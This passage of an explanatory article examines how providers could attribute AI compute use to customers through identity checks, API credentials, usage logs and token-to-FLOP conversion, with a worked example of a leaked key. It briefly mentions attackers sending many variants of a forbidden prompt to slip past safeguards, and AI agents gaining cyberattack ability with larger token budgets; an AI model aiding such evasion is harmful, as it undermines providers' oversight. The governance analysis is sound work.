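# Tracking who uses AI compute through identity-checked, metered model APIs

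## What tracking compute through model APIs means

Tracking AI compute through model APIs means using a provider's customer and billing records to find out who is using the computing power, or "compute", behind its AI models, and how much. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let customers' software send requests through an API (application programming interface) to models that run on the provider's computers. Each request carries a credential, and the provider counts what the request consumes so that it can charge for it. Providers keep these records for their own accounts, but a regulator or an auditor could also use them. Policy researchers have for some years looked to compute as a point of oversight for advanced AI, and these records already link some of it to named customers. The main difficulty is checking that the names are correct.

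### From a request to a bill

To use the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *API overview*, a customer opens an account on the company's web console and creates an API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request. The request goes to an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns a model's output. Anthropic's servers identify the organisation the key belongs to and include that organisation's identifier and a unique number for the request in the reply. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes a similar arrangement, in which each request counts towards the usage of one organisation and one project within it.

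OpenAI accepts API keys as bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the specification for sending such credentials over the web, explains that any party that has a bearer credential can use it. A request with a valid key therefore shows that the sender has the key, but not who the sender is. OpenAI tells customers not to share their keys or put them in code that runs in a browser or an app, where other people could copy them.

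Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. Providers meter usage by recording how many tokens go in and come out for each request. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* gives a minimal usage record, with 13 input tokens and 7 output tokens. A record for a harder request, in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Of those output tokens, 1,024 are reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working towards its answer. The customer pays for them but never sees them, so judging the request by the length of the reply would miss 86 per cent of the output.

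The bill follows by multiplication. A worked example on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread that answers meharaz733, in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, takes a request with 500 ordinary input tokens, 2,000 cached ones (text that the provider has processed before and can reuse at a discount) and 3,300 output tokens. The charge is then:

500 × input rate + 2,000 × cached-input rate + 3,300 × output rate

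The provider adds up such charges and bills the account holder, the person or organisation in whose name it records usage. Customers can also buy access to a model through another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, where the cloud company's identity system checks the credential and its billing system collects the money.

### Renting chips and buying output

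Renting chips is an older and better-studied way to use someone else's compute than calling a model through an API. A cloud company rents out AI chips in a data centre by the chip-hour, and the customer runs its own software on them. The customer can train a new model, run an existing one, or do something unrelated to AI. An API customer buys only a model's output, while the provider keeps the model and chooses the hardware and software that run it.

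Cloud companies and API providers record their customers' use differently. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that rented AI chips usually serve one customer at a time. The cloud company can therefore attribute each chip-hour to whoever rented the chip, but it often can't see what the customer is running. Some companies sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. An API provider knows which model ran and has to process every word of the request, but its chips serve many customers at once, so it measures each customer's use in tokens rather than hours.

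### Why governments wanted to know

Interest in who uses compute began with concern about China's access to rented chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, hoping to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. The rules did not cover cloud services, so Chinese companies could still use the same chips remotely, as the Washington think tank CNAS described in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Both arrangements were legal under American law, though the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would let the government restrict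 them. The significance of this scale is open to argument, as Tan notes that 2,300 chips are enough to adjust a leading model but far too few to train a new one.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, added a second reason that wasn't tied to any particular country. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes so much compute that very few organisations attempt it. A government that could see who was buying compute on that scale would know who was building such models, and might get some warning of a sudden advance.

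Egan and Heim based their proposal on banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require American banks to establish who a client is and who owns or controls it, monitor the account, and report suspicious activity. They wanted cloud companies to do the same for their largest AI customers. Each customer would provide its registration details, the names of its directors and beneficial owners (anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it), and a general description of what it wanted the compute for. The requirement would apply only above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. At that level, it would have applied to a handful of customers.

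A threshold needs a unit, and the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Cloud companies do not bill in FLOP. Egan and Heim's answer was that they bill in chip-hours, which convert easily, and they pressed the point again in December 2023 in the comment on controlled chips, which they sent to the US Commerce Department. Billing practice, they argued, already shows how much compute each customer uses, so oversight at this level requires no new intrusion into customers' affairs. The conversion is

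FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved

An executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, assuming the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost at least $350 million at $5 each. Any cloud company would notice a customer ordering that much compute, but for customers whose use builds up gradually, Heim and Egan suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

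Egan and Heim acknowledged the limits of billing records. The records give the most compute a customer could have used, which may have been spread over many small jobs. A customer can also divide a big job among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold, much as bank customers once split deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Customers can state their purpose, but Egan and Heim conceded that this is hard to verify. They hoped traffic patterns would help, because training ties thousands of chips tightly together, while a model that serves the public sends a steady flow of data to many addresses, with dips at night. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued more generally that compute providers should act as intermediaries for AI regulation.

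### Why attention has moved to inference

Those patterns could separate training from inference, the computation used to run a trained model. Egan and Heim wanted to detect training, and they excluded inference from their proposal in a footnote. Regulations have also focused on training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), and the American executive order, since revoked, also counted training compute. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, that neither the Act nor the order imposes any obligation on inference.

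That omission matters because a model's abilities are not fixed once training ends. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports tests in which AI agents got larger and larger token budgets for the same tasks. On software engineering tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent. In one set of cybersecurity problems, about 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably solve security problems that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, and with 50 million they could reliably solve problems that take roughly 14 hours. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check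 its own work, as it can with code.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 per cent when models attacked two simulated networks, and that this required no particular sophistication from the operator. A customer with an ordinary API account can buy that increase without training anything, and the clearest trace in the provider's records is a higher token count.

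Training compute has become a weaker guide to which models deserve attention. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that a threshold at that level could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. A lower threshold covers more models but still doesn't track how people use them.

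The cloud scheme may not transfer directly to APIs. Ansari observes that KYC for training deals with a few large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas an API receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. No single request stands out as an order for 48,000 chips does. APIs also carry only part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, so even perfect records from all three would have left out most of it.

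### Four questions and one misleading record

A scheme for tracking who uses how much compute may have to answer four questions: who holds the account, who the end user is, how much compute the requests used, and what the output was for. The end user is the person or organisation that sends the request and uses the output. Heim and Egan already distinguished who uses a chip from what it is used for. With an API, the end user can also differ from the customer who holds the account.

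Suppose a furniture retailer, Fenwick, opens an account to run a customer-service assistant on its website and passes every identity check. Fenwick gives its API key to the contractor that built the site, and the contractor also uses the key at night for another client, without telling Fenwick. In March the account uses a billion tokens. The provider meters them correctly, and Fenwick pays the bill because it has never had one like it before and assumes this is what AI costs. According to the provider's records, Fenwick used all the tokens for customer service, but 900 million of them went to the contractor's other client, a company the provider has never heard of. That company was collecting the model's answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

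That record is accurate, since Fenwick holds the account and the account used a billion tokens. Errors arise when someone assumes that the account holder is the end user and that the stated purpose is the real one. More careful metering or a stricter check of Fenwick's documents would not prevent them. The text of the requests might reveal the contractor's client, but only if the provider has kept it and reads it. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and count one organisation as twenty modest customers because it spreads its work over twenty accounts.

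Attribution means assigning recorded usage to the party actually responsible for it, and it takes several steps. The provider first has to verify its customers, tie each request to one of them, and convert the metered tokens into compute. The next step is to account for use by people other than the account holder. Some of this use is open and permitted, as when colleagues share a key or an application passes on its own customers' requests. Some is theft through leaked keys, stolen credentials or exposed endpoints, and some comes from unauthorised resellers, who run buyers' requests through pools of accounts. Whoever keeps the record then has to look for remaining false attributions and estimate the size of the error before reporting usage to a regulator, preferably without disclosing what the customers wrote.

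## Verifying customers and tying each request to them

Attribution starts with the account, so the provider first has to establish who opened it. It can ask for anything from an email address to the names of a company's owners, though requiring stronger proof tends to burden honest customers more.

### What each kind of proof establishes

An email address shows that someone controls an inbox, but anyone can open one in a minute, so the address is weak evidence of identity. An address at a company's own domain is better because the company decides who gets one. Phone numbers are a little harder to collect in bulk. Entering a code sent by text message shows that the customer can receive messages at that number, but people can rent numbers for this purpose. Neither check is much trouble for an honest customer.

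A bank has usually identified the holder of a payment card, but the provider doesn't see the bank's records. It sees a name, a card number and a payment that went through, and the card may be prepaid, stolen or an employer's. Requiring a card also shuts out people whose cards don't work abroad. Cards do help with tracking, since the same card on ten accounts suggests that the accounts belong together.

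Government ID links an account to one person. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the original physical document and may also ask for a live selfie. They reject photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences. The check establishes that a particular person had a particular document that day, but that person may be acting for someone else and may never use the account again. Honest customers have to submit a passport or similar ID, and those whose country or document isn't accepted can't pass.

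For a company, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the legal name, the address, a tax or registration number if requested, official documents, and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with government registers. A match shows that the company exists, but a shell company with no staff or business could also match. The paperwork is routine for an established firm but awkward for a research group or a start-up that hasn't registered yet.

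A beneficial ownership check goes further and identifies the people who own or control the company. This may be the most useful information for tracking compute, because it could show that twenty newly registered companies belong to one person. Egan and Heim included it in their scheme for cloud providers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes it in its published list of what a business has to supply. It is also the most laborious check, because ownership can run through several companies in several countries and the provider often has little information beyond what the customer declares.

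### What OpenAI and Anthropic check now

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025, saying that a small minority of developers were using its API in breach of its policies. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that one government ID could originally verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI has since tightened the rule so that an individual can verify only one account or organisation. Someone who wants twenty verified accounts therefore has to find twenty people willing to show government ID.

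The check applies to certain products and models, and a customer who fails it keeps its existing access. Anthropic's checks are selective too. It started asking for ID in April 2026, TechRadar reported. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as another safety or compliance measure. A customer with an ordinary API account may therefore have shown no ID to either company. For Anthropic's checks, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies, which Anthropic can consult when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

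OpenAI's limit has blocked honest customers. In a thread on its developer forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a user had verified a personal account first and then could not verify the business account, the one they needed. The advice was to try an ID that had not already verified an organisation, or wait 90 days. The present rule doesn't mention a waiting period. In another thread, *Unable to reset the verification link*, a user had been stuck for more than a month and was working through a personal account instead, with unexpected charges. The identity check made the usage record less accurate in that case, because it moved work from the business account to a personal one.

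Both companies vet customers much more strictly before relaxing their safeguards for cybersecurity work. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now governs a service called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do. Individuals also go through government ID and KYC checks, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has also required individuals to have a physical security key whose sign-in secret cannot be copied.

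Even these checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts, and asked their owners to reapply.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can join only the lowest, Defense Access, and must show ID and describe their security work. Red Team Access by default covers only authorised attacks on a member's own systems, and a testing firm needs outside evidence to join, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and submit something like a redacted test report. The US government takes part in reviewing applications for the top tier, which covers tests on systems such as power grids. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself and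 warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, though Red Team applicants currently wait longer.

These programmes also restrict who can use the access. OpenAI forbids members to resell it or pass it on to outside users. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a member offers to customers, and doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. If members keep to these terms, the account holder is more likely than elsewhere to be the end user. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the identity and use-case checks won't prevent all misuse.

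### Whether to check everyone

The argument for selective checks is mainly about harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and vetted purposes, so that an attacker has fewer points of access to try. On this view, there is little reason to ask for a passport from a student who wants an essay summarised. Universal checks would also create a large store of identity documents that could be stolen, and would lock out many more people like the two on OpenAI's forum.

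The argument for checking everyone is stronger when the aim is to count compute. Suppose a provider asks for ID only from customers who use more than a billion tokens a month. A customer with 20 accounts, each opened with a different email address and each using 60 million tokens, uses 1.2 billion and is never asked. The provider can't add up each customer's usage unless it already knows which accounts belong to the same customer. Even when a single account crosses the threshold, the provider has by then served a billion tokens to someone it hasn't identified.

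Scaling identity checks to a customer's usage looks more defensible than requiring ID from everyone, since a determined buyer can get around universal ID checks by paying other people to open accounts. The provider would take an email address, a phone number and a card from every customer and look for accounts that share them. It would ask for ID and company registration above a modest volume, and for beneficial owners only from the largest customers. This scheme would still miss a buyer who used a different card and phone number for each account, but it would put most of the burden on the customers who use most of the compute.

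### The chain from person to request

Verifying a customer's identity doesn't tell the provider who sent a particular request. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals get into a machine that is logging in and hijack its credential. Several links connect the verified person to a given request, and each can fail separately.

| Link | What the provider has on record | How it can break |
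|---|---|---|
| Person to organisation | Who passed the check, and for which company | The person leaves, or was fronting for someone else |
| Organisation to project | The part of the account set aside for one purpose | Staff use it for other work |
| Project to key | The key and, for some keys, its owner | The key has no owner, or several people share it |
| Key to request | Which key came with the request, when, and how many tokens it used | Someone else has a copy of the key |

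OpenAI verifies the organisation, not each of its users, as Litan pointed out, so a company with 500 developers may have only one verified person. A company can also appear more than once in the records. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Console account, which is for the API, as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. Anyone working out the company's total use has to know about both accounts and add the two together.

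A project, which Anthropic calls a workspace, can narrow attribution to one kind of work. OpenAI uses projects this way for Daybreak. An owner of the organisation turns on access for a named project, and a request gets the relaxed safeguards only if it uses a key from that project and specifies a tier. The record can then show which part of the company used the restricted access, but not which employee.

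The link from project to key depends on the kind of key, and Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three. A personal key belongs to one user and stops working when that user leaves the organisation. A service account key belongs to a named identity for a piece of software. A workspace key, the oldest kind, belongs to nobody in particular and keeps working after the employee who created it has left. Anthropic now calls workspace keys "legacy" and recommends replacing them, but they still work. Sharing a personal key can also make the record misleading, because everything colleagues do with it appears under its owner's name.

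Ansari's taxonomy includes account identity and request tracing as a single mechanism, which he rated ready for use because all the major providers already have the technical parts. He also assessed it against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of capability and four roles, such as end user and deployer. Of the six to which the mechanism was relevant, he judged it adequate against two, partly effective against two and inadequate against two.

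### Why an API key works for anyone

The weakest step is usually tying a request to the verified customer, because an ordinary API key is a bearer credential. The provider ordinarily checks only that the key is active, so a request from a stranger's laptop works as well as one from the customer's server. Developers like API keys for the same reason, since they can paste one into a script and it works.

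The simplest improvement is to make the key expire. When customers create a key, Anthropic lets them choose a lifetime from three hours to 30 days, a custom period, or no expiry. Expiry deals with forgotten keys, such as one left in an old program that somebody finds two years later. It gives no protection before the expiry date, so someone who copies a seven-day key on its second day has about five days to use it.

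Workload identity removes the stored key altogether. A company's software usually runs on a platform that can already vouch for it, such as a cloud service, and the provider can rely on that. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange:

1. The platform gives the program a signed statement of which program it is.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the details with rules that the customer has set.
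3. Anthropic returns a temporary credential tied to a service account.
4. The program sends that credential with each request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The temporary credential lasts an hour by default, but no more than twice the time left on the signed statement, with a minimum of 60 seconds. A program whose statement has ten minutes left gets a credential for 20 minutes. According to *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, Anthropic records each exchange and each request against the service account. This improves attribution, and programs that used to share a key can each have their own identity.

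The remaining risks come partly from configuration. OpenAI, which offers a similar exchange, lets customers write rules with wildcards, and a rule that accepts every code repository in a company makes all of them look like one service account. An intruder who controls the platform that signs the statements can obtain valid credentials. A company moving over from API keys may also believe it has stopped using them when it hasn't, because if an old key is still in the program's settings, Anthropic's software uses it instead of the new method and gives no warning. The temporary credential is still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires.

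Sender-bound credentials address that last weakness. They work only for a sender who can prove possession of a private key, a secret that never leaves the sender's machine, so a stolen credential is useless without that key. In mutual TLS, the customer's software presents a certificate when it opens the connection and proves that it has the matching private key. The provider can then issue a credential that is valid only with that certificate. DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties the credential to a key without using certificates. The software signs a short statement for each request, giving the address it is calling and the time, and the provider checks the signature against the key tied to the credential.

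OpenAI offers partial protection against the misuse of credentials. Its *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* describes a system in which a program exchanges a certificate for a temporary credential, then presents both a certificate and the credential with each request. OpenAI accepts any certificate that meets the customer's current policy, even if it isn't the one exchanged for the credential. An outsider who steals only the credential can't use it, but an employee with an acceptable certificate could use a credential issued to another program, and the usage would appear under that program's service account. OpenAI also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates during the exchange, so a customer whose certificate is stolen has to block it by changing its own settings.

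With a network allow-list, the customer lists its own internet addresses and the provider rejects requests that use the customer's key from anywhere else. This stops the most common kind of outsider, someone using a copied key from their own computer, but not someone inside the customer's network or an intruder who sends requests through the customer's server. Allow-lists are also hard to maintain for staff who travel and for software whose address keeps changing. OpenAI requires an allow-list for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it offers only to approved Red-tier organisations.

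Anthropic is using its cyber programme to move customers off ordinary API keys. Members with Defense Access can currently use only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they will not be able to use API keys. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys. But none of these methods identifies an end user whom the customer willingly serves. A certificate can show that a request came from the customer's machine, but not who wrote the prompt or where that person is.

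### What the logs hold, and for how long

After a request, the provider keeps a usage record and may keep the text for a while. The usage record contains the organisation, the project, the model and the token counts needed for billing. OpenAI classes billing information and usage statistics as "system data" and treats them separately from what customers write. The text goes into abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated checks. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Some features store content for other reasons, and uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.

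Anthropic's own pages differ on how long it keeps the inputs and outputs of API requests. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a limit of 30 days, while the more recent *API and data retention* says that Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. If an automated check flags a conversation as a breach of the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the check's score for up to seven. Ansari notes that Google's Vertex AI has a standard retention period of 90 days, and one of 60 days for certain advanced models covered by a separate safety agreement.

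For those most capable models, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention since June 2026, even for most customers whose contracts otherwise rule out storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each looks unremarkable on its own. Misattributed use can also be hard to detect from a single request, because a stranger's request can look just like the customer's. OpenAI is testing a system that would look for patterns across requests without keeping the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

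When a contract excludes content from the logs, the provider still meters the customer's usage for billing. But for those customers, and for all others once the retention period ends, the provider knows how many tokens an account used but lacks the content, which is its best evidence of who used them.

### A verified company and an unknown user

Fenwick, the furniture retailer, is an example of how this works when nobody at the company has done anything wrong. Its finance director passes the ID check, and its registration number matches the public register. The company opens a workspace for its website assistant, and a developer creates a workspace key with no expiry date. The developer leaves in January. On 3 April, an unknown person who has obtained a copy of the key starts sending requests.

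The provider looks up the key and correctly finds that it is active and belongs to the assistant's workspace, which belongs to Fenwick, a verified company with a verified director. The provider runs the model and adds the tokens to Fenwick's account. By the end of the month, the stranger has used 600 million tokens. The failure occurred between the key and the request, so the records connecting the key to Fenwick could not have revealed it. The connection between the workspace and the key was already weak, because the key stayed active after the only person likely to notice its use at night had left.

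A personal key would have stopped working when the developer left, and a 30-day key would have expired by early March at the latest. With workload identity, there would have been no permanent key to copy. An allow-list would have blocked the stranger's first request, and the refusal would have been a useful warning. If the stranger had instead broken into the server that runs the assistant, all these defences could have failed, because the requests would have come from Fenwick's machine with Fenwick's credentials.

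Fenwick gets the bill on 1 May and queries it on 12 May. The provider in this example keeps text for 30 days, so it has already deleted the prompts from 3 to 11 April. If the stranger used the key evenly through the month, those were about a third of the stranger's prompts. The remaining prompts have nothing to do with furniture, which is good evidence that Fenwick didn't write them. The provider may also have the network addresses the requests came from, but these might lead only to a rented server. The provider can disable the key and take the 600 million tokens off Fenwick's total, but it has no other customer to assign them to.

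## Converting metered tokens into compute

The provider in Fenwick's case knows that a stranger used 600 million tokens. But a token is a unit of text, and one model may need a hundred times as much computation as another to process it. Comparing customers who use different models, or comparing their use with the FLOP thresholds in regulations, requires converting tokens into compute. The arithmetic is short, and most of the uncertainty comes from the model's size, which providers of closed models usually keep secret.

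### What a usage record contains

Ansari compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four supply token counts for each request. Anthropic's record has separate fields for ordinary input, input written to a cache, input read from the cache, and output. It also gives the number of reasoning tokens, which are already included in the output count. Some input figures may also include cached tokens, so anyone adding up the fields has to know which ones overlap.

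Some records also give a region. Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose between processing in the United States and anywhere. Ansari points out that such fields show where the provider admitted and routed a request, not which chips ran it. He also found no provider that reports the energy used by each request, which would provide a separate check on the compute.

### From tokens to FLOP

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training has fixed. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number that depends on the text so far and adds the result to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, for each parameter. If N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and T is the number of tokens it processes, then:

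inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N × T

Input and output tokens count equally, since each passes through the model once.

The same reasoning gives the usual estimate of training compute, which is about 6 × N × T for large models that use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should calculate training compute under the AI Act, give this estimate with P and D in place of N and T. Training includes the same forward pass as inference, at 2 × N per token, and adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much compute.

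### Corrections to the estimate

Long contexts raise the true figure. A model compares each new token with the tokens before it, a step called attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. A model with 100 billion parameters might have 80 layers and represent each token in each layer as 10,000 numbers. Each earlier token then adds about 4 × 80 × 10,000 FLOP, or 3.2 million, to the 200 billion that the parameters require. A thousand earlier tokens add less than 2 per cent, but about 60,000 double the compute needed for the new token. A coding agent that has read many files can easily reach that length, unlike a short chat. Some newer models use forms of attention that need less compute, so the correction varies between models.

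The Commission's guidelines let developers ignore attention when a model's parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. This looks like a mistake. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass that test with a context of hundreds of billions of tokens, even though attention would dominate the compute at far shorter contexts. The test makes sense if the parameter count is replaced with the model's width, which is 10,000 in the example above.

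Caching lowers the figure. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the provider can store the model's intermediate results and reuse them. The model doesn't process the cached tokens again, so they drop out of T, although new tokens still have to attend to them. Tokens still need the full computation the first time the provider caches them. The reduction also depends on how closely requests follow one another, because OpenAI's ordinary cache expires after 5 to 10 minutes without use and lasts an hour at most, according to Ansari.

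In a sparse model, N is much smaller than the advertised size because the model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* describes a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) labels Amazon's Ergo as having 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Using the total would overstate Ergo's compute twentyfold. Ansari suggests logging which experts each request activates, as a clue to the kind of work, but no provider he examined shows customers that information. For counting compute, one active-parameter figure per model would usually be enough, because most designs use the same number of experts for every token.

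Speculative decoding uses compute that the token count doesn't include. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and accepts them up to the first one it rejects. Suppose a draft model with 5 billion parameters proposes four tokens at a time for a model with 100 billion, and the large model accepts three of them on average. The large model processes five positions, the four proposed tokens and the one before them, and the output is four tokens, the three accepted and one that the large model adds. Including the draft model, each token takes about 260 billion FLOP instead of 200 billion. The customer gets a faster answer and the same token count, but the compute is 30 per cent higher than the formula gives. Ansari considered including draft-model accounting in his taxonomy but dropped it because he found at most one academic source and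 no provider that offered it.

A provider can check its corrected estimates against the total compute of its fleet, which it can calculate from chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies. The estimates for all its customers should add up to roughly that total. A large shortfall would point to work that the token counts miss, such as draft models or the automated checks that providers run on requests.

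### A worked example

Suppose a customer uses 10 billion tokens in a month, made up of 8 billion input tokens and 2 billion output tokens, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The compute is:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At this rate the customer would need more than 400 years to reach the threshold, though the comparison only gives a sense of scale because the customer is not training a model. The month's work would occupy two Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Chips often run less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time, and at 10 per cent of peak the work would occupy eight chips.

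| Assumption | Compute in the month (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, nothing cached | 2 × 10^21 | 1/5,000 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 6 × 10^21 | about 1/1,700 |
| 33 billion active parameters | 6.7 × 10^20 | 1/15,000 |
| 100 billion, with half the input cached | 1.2 × 10^21 | about 1/8,300 |
| 33 billion, with half the input cached | 4 × 10^20 | 1/25,000 |

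Caching half the input removes 4 billion tokens and cuts the estimate by 40 per cent. The usage record lists cached tokens, so anyone who has it can make that correction exactly. An error in N is worse because it can't be detected from the record and changes the estimate by the same factor. Together, the two uncertainties spread the estimate over a factor of 15. That range hardly matters for judging whether this customer is using compute on the scale of a frontier training run, since the answer is the same in every row, but it matters a great deal for ranking two customers who use different models.

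Use that takes few FLOP can still be important. On a model of the size assumed here, the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for its 14-hour security problems would take 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. Distillation can also matter greatly with a modest amount of compute.

### When the model's size is secret

Outsiders can't apply the formula to most leading models, because their developers do not publish N. A customer knows exactly how many tokens it has used, and a regulator could obtain the same count, but both would have to guess N to convert it into FLOP. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put that model's 2.8 trillion parameters at the upper end of the possible sizes for Claude Opus and near the bottom of those for Claude Mythos. These are guesses at total parameters, not active ones. An uncertainty of a factor of three in either direction therefore seems reasonable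 for N, though the true uncertainty may be larger.

Price is the obvious substitute, since providers publish it and larger models generally cost more to run, but it also reflects speed, demand and profit. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens when it launched the model in October 2026. A version that ran two to three times faster cost twice as much, except for cached input, which cost the same. If the fast version is the same model, it probably uses about as many FLOP per token, and its customers are paying for the provider to arrange its chips less economically.

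The gap between input and output prices also suggests that price may be a better guide to chip time than to FLOP. Moonshot charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, though by the formula both take the same number of FLOP. A model can read thousands of input tokens in parallel but usually has to write its answer step by step, which occupies the chips for longer per token.

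Price comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence of compute. The customer in the worked example would pay Moonshot $36,000 for the month, before any discount for caching. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token, so the same use would cost $72,000, but this doesn't show that Opus needs twice the compute, because Anthropic might have a higher margin. An outsider can use price to distinguish a tiny model from a huge one, and perhaps to rank a single company's models, but not to determine N.

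A regulator with the power to demand information wouldn't need to estimate compute from prices. The provider could disclose each model's active parameters in confidence, or report customers' compute in FLOP and let an auditor check the conversion. The Commission already expects developers' estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that knows its models' active parameters and measures the effects of attention and draft models could probably estimate inference compute about as accurately, but an outsider working from prices could not.

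### Fine-tuning and the EU's one-third rule

Some providers also let customers train a model further through the API (fine-tuning). The provider trains a version of the model on examples the customer uploads, then hosts it for the customer to use. This training takes about 6 × N × T FLOP, where T counts each token once per pass through the data. With 1 billion tokens of examples, three passes and 100 billion active parameters, the compute comes to 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly as much as the 10 billion tokens of inference in the worked example. Many providers leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which lowers the estimate to roughly 4 × N × T.

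A company that changes a model enough can become responsible for the result under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines treat a "downstream modifier" as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Customers often don't know how much compute the original took. If they can't reasonably be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces that figure with one of its own thresholds:

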